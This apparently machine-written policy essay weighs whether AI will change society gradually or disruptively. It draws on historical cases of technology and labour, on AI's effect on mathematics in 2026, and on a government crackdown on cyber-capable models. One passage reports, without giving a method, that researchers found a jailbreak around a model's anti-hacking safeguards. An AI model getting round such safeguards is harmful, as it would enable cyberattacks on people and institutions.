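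Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 because he thought models were not yet good enough at checking and correcting their own reasoning to pose a catastrophic risk. He promised to reconsider if that changed, and he changed his mind within a few weeks of the release of OpenAI's o1 model that September. A year later he supported SB 53. Ball set a good example by saying in advance what evidence would move him, but the state took a year to pass a law after he had seen that evidence, and models improved a great deal in the meantime.

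For more advanced systems, Ball has proposed that the government license private regulators. Developers who met these regulators' safety standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over what their users did.

### What they would still prepare for

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to *nonproliferation*, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it has already spread too widely for such limits to work, and that relying on a few controlled models creates a single point of failure. If someone steals one of those models, a society with no other defences is vulnerable.

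"AI as Normal Technology" sorts policies for resilience into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the ability to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government. The third consists of specific defences, such as early warning systems and incident reports. The paper considers these three groups worthwhile however AI develops. The fourth includes encouraging competition and open release of models, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable for competition policy but not for open release, because nobody can undo it.

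In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of AI's dangers. They qualified their position in a reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Their case for slow economic change depends on how long organisations take to adopt AI, but attackers do not have to wait for organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

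They still expect AI to benefit defenders in the end. For years, programs have automatically searched for software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of full access to their own code. Adjusting to the internet was still painful, and at one point a 15-year-old shut down several of the largest shopping and search sites.

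The essay also explains why governments neglect resilience. Resilience needs money from legislators, cooperation between agencies and work by thousands of hospitals and schools, whereas a president acting almost alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restricting the companies is also more satisfying, because it puts the burden on those who created the risk.

Thierer would add public education and help for people to adapt. Ball favours no-regret measures, and helped to write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as a list of them. It includes screening synthetic DNA orders and sharing warnings about AI-related cyberattacks. These lists overlap heavily with Winter and Bullock's recommendations, but Ball and Thierer would require stronger evidence before adding new duties for companies.

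### Societal resilience in practice

*Societal resilience* is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, groups possible measures by these four functions. The table gives some of its examples.

| Shock | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Detect outbreaks early and quarantine people | Use stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Strengthen international rules |
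| Cyberattack | Require a second proof of identity at login | Isolate infected systems and run on backups | Restore data from offline copies | Report incidents so that others learn |
| Fake images and video | Teach people what AI can produce | Detect and label fakes quickly | Tell the public what was false | Make those responsible liable |
| Job losses | Watch for occupations at risk | Pay unemployment insurance | Retrain workers | Support lifelong learning |

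The measures depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a government could retrain displaced workers but fail to pay their benefits in the meantime because its benefits office was overloaded.

Most of the examples come from experience with older dangers, and the report found little concrete evidence about how well they work against AI. Little money has gone into finding out. The UK's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for research on protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI alone was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience to AI is only one of the causes it will support. Companies predictably underinvest in resilience because they receive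 only a small part of the benefit.

Another difficulty listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is preparing for unknown kinds of incidents. General abilities such as restoring data from backups help because they work whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent.

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) try to measure how well a country is placed to handle shocks. Their indicators fall into three categories. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, *coping capacity* covers the resources available immediately after a shock, and *adaptive capacity* covers policies that reduce the danger over a longer period. Their prototype is limited to cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks.

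They tried it on Australia, using public data. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It did not require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. A planner who looked only at an international index that placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity would have missed that only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

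The trial did not produce an overall score, and the team had no baseline for deciding how much resilience is enough. Some indicators were also crude. The team used the number of software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, although most programmers are not security specialists. The framework can reveal obvious gaps, but nobody has shown that countries with better results suffer less harm from AI.

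Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, and applied it to Microsoft's public documents about AI agents. They ask, for instance, whether a company gives customers monitoring tools that show when an agent has failed. They also warn that "resilience" could become a buzzword that shifts responsibility from the companies creating a risk to the people exposed to it.

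None of these indicators would show whether the courts could handle twice as many lawsuits or the tax authority twice as many appeals. Someone preparing for the kind of disruption Hammond describes would have to add indicators that do.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Most American figures from late 2026 suggest gradual change. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a Census Bureau finding that a quarter of US businesses use AI, and that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

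Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although HRD America reported that hiring had stalled and that employers had cut 6,000 jobs overall. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count is rough because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI's role. It also leaves out people whom companies never hired.

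Mathematics has changed much faster. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI's help, followed in November. The hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI also now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

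Narayanan and Kapoor's theory can explain part of this contrast. They observed that AI learned chess in hours because a program can play itself millions of times, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Computers can check many proofs and programs easily, and nobody needs a licence or a new factory to use them. The theory therefore predicts rapid change in some occupations and slow change in the economy as a whole.

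### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. They had started using it without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything.

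The reply adds that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few barriers to using their own models, so they could automate their research long before most businesses had reorganised. The resulting systems could help remove the other barriers, for example by finding ways through bureaucracy. In the earlier 30-year example, this would shorten the last two stages as well as the first two.

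Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot overcome obstacles outside the AI system. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself repeatedly.

The evidence on doctors is compatible with the evidence on profits. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan today, while the hospital's staffing and billing stay the same for years. But this kind of adoption is awkward for regulators, because it can become common before any institution has tested it or decided who is responsible for mistakes.

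The two teams later found that they agreed on a good deal. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), both supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast failed within a year, and both teams had underestimated the technology, including the one known for expecting rapid progress.

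### How slow change can still cause sudden shocks

A national average can hide severe disruption in particular occupations. Suppose a country has 160 million workers, spread evenly over 100 occupations. AI reaches the occupations one after another over 40 years, and each loses half its jobs within a year. On average, 2 million people lose their jobs each year. If they take six months to find new work, this adds only about 0.6 percentage points to national unemployment. Yet in each affected occupation, 800,000 people lose their jobs within a year. If the same change took ten years, it would add 2.5 points, which would be a serious national problem too.

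Something similar may already be happening on a small scale. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs attributed to AI. Those jobs raise national employment, but a graphic designer in her fifties probably can't become an electrician in another state. Mathematicians' careers, too, may change abruptly while national employment barely moves.

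Slow adoption can cause trouble when institutions take up AI more slowly than the people they serve. Imagine a court that receives and decides 100,000 cases a year. With AI's help, people file 20% more cases each year, while the court, still using its old tools, decides only 2% more. After three years it has a backlog of about 125,000 cases, more than it can decide in a year. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about attackers therefore also applies to ordinary litigants, who do not have to wait for the court to modernise before they sue.

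Someone can accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy and still expect a disruptive transition. Gradual change makes preparation easier, though, because a government that has seen AI disrupt customer service has time to improve its support for displaced workers before AI disrupts accounting. Gradual change also weakens the case for emergency powers and other measures designed for sudden change everywhere.

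### What would count against each view

| View | What would count against it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will change the economy over decades | Heavy job losses across many occupations, or a jump in productivity, within a few years | Low unemployment and little effect on profits |
| Automated research will soon transform society | AI companies automate their research, but progress does not accelerate or little changes outside them | Research has sped up, but its wider effects are still limited |
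| Existing law can deal with most harm | Serious harm that nobody can reverse or compensate, or lawful uses that overwhelm institutions | Courts and agencies are still functioning |
| Governments should wait for more evidence before passing expensive laws | Clear evidence arrives too late for a law to help | California took a year to act on evidence that convinced Ball |

The clearest test is whether companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade of the two teams' 2025 statement. Both teams agree that this would show the normal view had failed. They define strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. If those years pass and AI still needs close supervision in most jobs, the *AI 2027* view will look much weaker.

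More narrowly, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test the forecasting prediction in competitions, but the persuasion prediction is harder to test ethically, because in a realistic experiment they would be trying to persuade participants to do something that harms them.

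Ball's approach also has a test, based on what AI can do. He thinks today's models differ from transformative AI mainly in their ability to act purposefully over long periods and to learn lastingly from experience. Teams of agents now work for weeks at a time, so the first gap has narrowed considerably. By his reasoning, governments should now be willing to consider more measures than in 2025.

Unemployment is a poor early warning of disruption, whichever of these views is right, because it usually rises only after many people have lost their jobs. Hiring would probably fall sooner, since a firm can stop recruiting junior staff without dismissing anyone. Statistical agencies could publish monthly figures on new hires by age and occupation, starting with occupations where the work is done on a computer and the results are easy to check. Courts and benefits offices could publish monthly figures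 on new cases and waiting times.

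## How disruptive past technologies were when they turned out well

Preparing for a disruptive but successful AI transition makes most sense if earlier successful technologies were disruptive too. Hammond says that farming, printing and industrialisation all were. Disruption can mean lost livelihoods, political violence or the fall of a regime, and the milder forms don't always lead to the more severe ones. Economists and historians have good evidence that successful technologies destroy livelihoods, some evidence that they contribute to political violence, and much weaker evidence that they bring down regimes.

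### Half a century of slow wages

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. He calls this period *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's factory workers in the 1840s. According to estimates compiled by Allen (2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12% over those 60 years, a period longer than most working lives. Over the next 60 years, real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker.

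Allen's explanation is that the new machinery greatly increased the demand for capital. Profits took a growing share of income, factory owners reinvested them, and wages caught up only once the country had built enough factories and machines.

Other historians disagree about how long the pause lasted, or whether there was one. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein, using a different price index and allowing for unemployment, concluded in 1998 that the average working-class family's living standards improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. More recently, Nicholas Crafts found that labour's share of national income changed little. If he is right, workers fell behind mainly because the things they bought rose in price relative to the things they made, not because factory owners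 took a larger share.

It is also hard to know how much of the pause in wage growth machines caused. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, its population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and tariffs on grain kept bread expensive after the war. Without industrialisation, wages might well have fallen. The damage to particular trades is clearer. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 in 1820 to about 40,000 in 1850, after factory owners had installed power looms.

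### The telephone operators

The automation of American telephone exchanges allows a much better comparison than the industrialization of Britain, for which there is no identical country without machines. AT&T automated its exchanges one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. When a city switched, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% almost at once, which eliminated nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women there. (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.)

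Because women often changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared them with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than they would otherwise have been. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less.

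Women who came of age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, because employers hired more typists, secretaries and restaurant staff. Many of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Wages for young women do not seem to have fallen much either, although wage data from the period are limited.

Feigenbaum and Gross's study of telephone operators is probably the best study of what automation does to a whole occupation, but they could trace only about one operator in six and had to estimate each woman's pay from her occupation. Many women also left work when they married, so the study may not fully capture the harm to those who would have liked to stay.

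### How long local losses last

Cheap imports can eliminate jobs much as machines do, and economists have tracked the effects of imports for longer. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese exports after 1990. They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose factories competed with Chinese goods with those whose factories did not. American demand could also have driven imports, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, manufacturing employment fell by about 0.6% of the working-age population. They attributed roughly a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

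The surge in imports levelled off around 2010. In a later paper, the three economists found that employment rates and incomes in the worst-hit places were still depressed in 2019. The number of jobs there had recovered by then, according to *Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with colleagues. But most of the new jobs, in services such as health care and retail, went to young people and immigrants, and few to former factory workers.

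These studies compare places more exposed to Chinese imports with places less exposed, so they miss gains shared by both, such as lower prices for Chinese goods, and cannot show whether the country as a whole lost. Trade also differs from automation because it moves production abroad, whereas a factory that installs robots stays open and keeps buying from local suppliers. Even so, the results closely resemble those for telephone operators, in that a town or a generation can recover while most of the people who lost their jobs do not.

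### When adoption was fairly smooth

Electricity changed work at least as much as automatic telephone exchanges did, with less obvious harm. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl et al., 2021) studied American counties between 1910 and 1940. It used each area's hydroelectric potential to separate the effect of electricity from that of economic growth, which would have attracted power lines anyway. The average expansion of high-voltage lines raised the share of workers operating machines by 3.3 percentage points and cut the share of farmers by 2.1 points.

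Some of those farmers may have lost their land and others may have been glad to leave it, but county averages can't distinguish between them. Because the change took three decades, though, many families could adjust when their children chose factory work. Electricity also reached the countryside late. In the mid-1930s only about one in ten American farms had grid power, and connecting most of the others took government loans.

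The internet spread much faster. The share of American adults online rose from about 14% in 1995 to half in 2000, while unemployment fell to 4%. The worst losses came later, in a few trades. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2020, and many local papers closed. The internet would have looked almost painless in 2000, which is a reason for caution about the similarly reassuring employment figures of late 2026.

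### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Lost livelihoods can lead to violence, and the best evidence comes from the "Captain Swing" riots in England, named after the fictional leader whose name the rioters signed on their threatening letters. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had traditionally provided farm labourers with up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers burned barns, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 riots. The army put the riots down, and courts passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out 19.

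Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched farm surveys and 60 regional newspapers for mentions of threshing machines, such as advertisements for farms that had one. They compared the locations of the machines with those of riots across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a known machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

This difference could be misleading, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay. Clay parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830, but they had fewer riots once the machines had spread.

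The two methods give very different estimates of the machines' effect on riots. A simple comparison, adjusted for population and location, associates each known machine with about 0.35 extra riots. The soil method gives about 6.4. The average parish had 0.062 known machines and 0.31 riots, so the first estimate implies that machines caused about 7% of the riots (0.35 × 0.062 ≈ 0.02), while the second implies that they caused more riots than took place (6.4 × 0.062 ≈ 0.40).

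The first figure is probably too low, because most machines did not appear in newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of those parishes. The second figure is imprecise and may also include other effects of soil on unrest. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that threshing machines helped cause the riots, but not to say how many they caused.

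The riots had other causes too. The harvest was poor, revolutions had just broken out in France and Belgium, and landowners had enclosed common land where many labourers used to graze animals. In an article by the American Economic Association, Voth compares the riots to a wildfire and says the important question is why the forest was dry, since somebody will always throw a match.

The violence may also have slowed technological progress. An earlier draft, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The published article leaves this claim out, so the claim deserves less weight. If it is right, people who want the benefits of a technology have a selfish reason to help those it displaces.

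### Printing and religious war

Johannes Gutenberg set up his printing business in Mainz around 1450. Within about two centuries, Germany had gone through the Reformation, a huge peasant revolt and the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people. The press may be to blame for much of this.

The case that printing contributed to upheaval is strongest for the peasant revolt. *The German Peasants' War of 1525* (Kaufmann, 2026) emphasises the role of printing in the conflict, which merged protests of a kind that had usually stayed local. The Twelve Articles, the peasants' main list of demands, went through about 25 editions within a few months, so rebels in distant regions could adopt the same programme. Up to 100,000 people died in the war. An essay from R Street, a Washington think tank, argues that most famous "revolutions" hardly changed daily life within one lifetime. Its example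 is a German farmer born in 1500 who might have lived through the Reformation without leaving his village. That was true in much of Germany, but the war reached the southwest when such a farmer would have been about 25.

Europe had large revolts before it had the printing press. English peasants marched on London in 1381, and religious rebels in Bohemia fought off several crusades in the 1420s, a generation before Gutenberg. Venice and Paris became two of Europe's largest printing centres but remained Catholic. The Thirty Years' War began a century after Martin Luther's protest, and rulers fought it over territory and succession as well as religion. Nobody has a credible estimate of how many of the deaths in Europe's religious wars would have happened without the press.

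### Did regimes fall?

Printing offers better evidence about changes in government. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied the books that European cities printed between 1454 and 1600. Carrying books overland was expensive, they explain in an article for LSE, so what people could read depended heavily on local printers, and many cities had only one.

Dittmar and Seabold collected records of more than 295,000 publications and sorted the religious works into Protestant and Catholic by the vocabulary their writers used. They found that cities with more competing printers in 1517, when Luther circulated his theses, later printed more Protestant material. Cities with more of this material in the first years of the Reformation were also more likely to pass Reformation laws, which established public schools and expanded other public services.

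Competition among printers might have been stronger in cities that were already restless, so Dittmar and Seabold looked at printers who died shortly before 1517. A printer's death tended to break up cosy arrangements among local firms and bring in new ones, and its timing had nothing to do with religion. Cities where these deaths had increased competition printed more Protestant works and were more likely to change their laws.

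Dittmar and Seabold's research is fairly convincing evidence that printing helped to end the Catholic Church's monopoly in some German cities. But all the cities they compared had access to printing, so the research concerns how printers used the press rather than what Europe would have been like without it. German cities could also choose their religion more easily than French or Spanish ones. The research measured laws, which a city council could pass without bloodshed, rather than violence. It also links printed business manuals, which taught merchants arithmetic and bookkeeping, to faster city growth.

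Britain's government changed peacefully as well, and the monarchy and Parliament survived. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that constituencies near the Swing riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. The next year Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which redrew constituencies and let more men vote, though most still could not. Threshing machines therefore contributed a little to a major constitutional reform, because the riots against them frightened people who already had the vote.

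It is easy to find regime change around the time any important technology spread. The decades in which electricity spread included two world wars, the Russian Revolution and the collapse of democracy in much of Europe, but few historians blame electric power. Hammond's claim about printing and industrialisation therefore needs more evidence than timing. The studies of German cities and the Reform Act provide some of that evidence, and both describe reforms that many people would now welcome.

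| Technology | Lost livelihoods | Political violence | Change of regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Scribes lost work, but economists have studied them little | Helped the Peasants' War to spread, by an unknown amount | Contributed to Reformation laws in German cities |
| British industrialisation | Severe in some trades, with a disputed pause in wages generally | Threshing machines were one cause of the Swing riots | Contributed indirectly to the Reform Act |
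| Automatic telephone exchanges | Well documented for existing operators | None known | None known |
| Electricity | Gradual movement out of farming | Little | None that historians attribute to it |
| The early internet | Concentrated in a few trades, and mostly delayed | Little | None clearly due to it |

We can't estimate how often new technologies cause disruption from these five cases, because disruptive technologies attract more study. Economists studied threshing machines because labourers had rioted over them, while hardly anyone studies the refrigerator, which arrived peacefully. Most technologies chosen at random would probably be more like the refrigerator. But people who expect AI to be transformative compare it with the largest technologies in history, and disruption is much more common among those.

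### What softened the blow

Workers suffered less when other jobs were close by. In the half of Caprettini and Voth's parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, the association between threshing machines and riots was a third as strong as in the farther half, probably because a labourer who lost his winter work could move to town. The association was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less common land, since families there could still keep a cow or a few sheep. Both results come from simple comparisons, and the researchers treat them as suggestive.

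Telephone companies took two to three years to prepare an exchange for automation, and in some places up to 40% of operators left each year anyway. At that rate, if a company stopped making permanent hires three years before the switch, about 22% (0.6³) of its original staff would remain. Since the machines replaced up to 80% of operators, the company could in principle avoid almost all dismissals. But this estimate is based on every operator being equally likely to leave. Young women left often, while operators who had made a career of the job tended to stay, which helps explain why those over 25 lost the most.

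Some telephone companies also asked local businesses to hire their former staff. A 1933 government report followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, though many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

Later cohorts' prospects depended on whether other employers were hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation did more lasting harm in cities dominated by manufacturing, which offered young women fewer office jobs, and in places where the Great Depression had reduced hiring. Most of these protections were a matter of luck, since an operator in a city with growing insurance companies had done nothing to deserve better prospects than one in a steel town during a slump.

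### Is the past too mild a guide to AI, or too harsh?

People usually had more time to adapt to earlier technologies. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, 44 years before farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains why AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate telephone switching, even though inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s. In a 2026 RAND podcast, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr points out that Britain spent 50 to 75 years on reforms such as limits on child labour and rights for workers. He thinks countries have years rather than decades to adapt to AI.

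Change that was slow nationally could still be sudden locally, as in the earlier example of 100 occupations. Once an exchange was ready, engineers could switch a whole city to dial telephones in a few minutes.

AI's breadth may be a greater problem than its speed. Mazarr notes that electricity transformed some industries without changing how teachers taught, whereas AI could affect almost every activity at once. When telephone operators' jobs were automated, young women could become typists instead because typing was not being automated at the same time. Suppose a machine eliminates some jobs and all other jobs grow by 1% a year. Replacing the lost jobs would take about two years if the machine eliminated 2% of all jobs, but about 22 years if it eliminated 20%. Growth could be faster if AI made the economy much richer, or slower if AI also took many of the new jobs.

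The past may also have been harsher than the present. Farm labourers in 1830 could not vote and often lived close to hunger. Most rich countries now have elections, unemployment insurance and public health care or something like it, so a similar loss of work should be less likely to lead to arson. After the China shock, American voters in exposed areas moved towards more extreme candidates but did not turn to arson. Feigenbaum and Gross also argued in 2024 that telephone operators had lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk from AI would, because the machine replaced one whole job instead of some of the tasks in many jobs.

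The historical cases probably understate how many occupations AI could affect at once and overstate how much violence would follow. They give little guidance on regime change in either direction.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a current example of success causing disruption. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report. A program has checked all of the proof's roughly 17 million lines of code, but people do not yet understand the argument. A month before the proof, the prominent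 mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050.

This has been a very good year for learning which theorems are true, but many young mathematicians are discouraged. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates) at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to the Chinese blog 严肃的人口学八卦 (2026), in *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群*, the survey also found that 76.3% thought AI would make it harder to get a job leading to a permanent post, and 76.5% felt less motivated to do research.

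Competition pushes even reluctant mathematicians to use AI. 凤凰网 reports that more than half of the survey respondents who used it for research did not enjoy doing so. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, and 62% of those with any subscription paid for it themselves. One respondent wrote that papers built on proofs discovered by AI were good for a CV but nothing to be proud of. Another described a visiting student who heard about a laboratory's unfinished work and then sent its head an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

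Brandenberger and colleagues warn that their survey is informal and not rigorous. They sent an online form to colleagues, who passed it on through mailing lists and group chats, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so opinions may since have become gloomier. Because the survey measured expectations, it is good evidence of distress, but it does not show that universities have cut jobs or that young mathematicians have left in large numbers. Some respondents thought demand for mathematicians might just as easily rise, because somebody will have to keep up with what AI produces. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports a similar view from Tao, who suggests that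 proofs may soon arrive faster than people can review them, leaving mathematicians to decide which results matter.

Among telephone operators, older women lost the most, while those who had not yet entered the trade found other work. In mathematics, age has had the opposite effect, because senior professors have permanent jobs and can enjoy the new tools. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, writes that at this stage in his career AI is "a fantastic tool", although he also fears the field could lose something irreversibly. A fifth-year doctoral student has already invested as much as many operators had, but has no permanent job to protect her.

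AI may also harm the training of new mathematicians. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed help with some simple but tedious calculations. AI could easily do them now, but the respondent learned a great deal from the work and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. If professors give all such problems to AI, in twenty years few people may have the experience to judge what it produces. This respondent wants professors to keep giving students small projects even when AI could finish them sooner. Other respondents worry more about money, since a university may prefer buying a professor $2,000 of computing to paying a postdoc $40,000 a year.

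## Whether prepared governments respond better or overreach

Preparing for a disruptive AI transition is worthwhile only if prepared governments handle crises better than unprepared ones. Prepared governments may plan for the wrong crisis or misuse the powers they acquire. The United States faced a small test in 2026, after an AI company built a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

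### The Mythos episode

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar tool.

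Some officials wanted compulsory checks. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for companies to prove AI models safe before release, as they must with new drugs. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that President Trump pulled an early version of an executive order amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive. He signed another on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, developers could choose to let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

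A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already worried about attacks on the financial system. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

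On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its customers' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular leading AI model. It came ten days after the president signed the order on voluntary review.

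The administration next put pressure on OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and customers began to regain access the next day.

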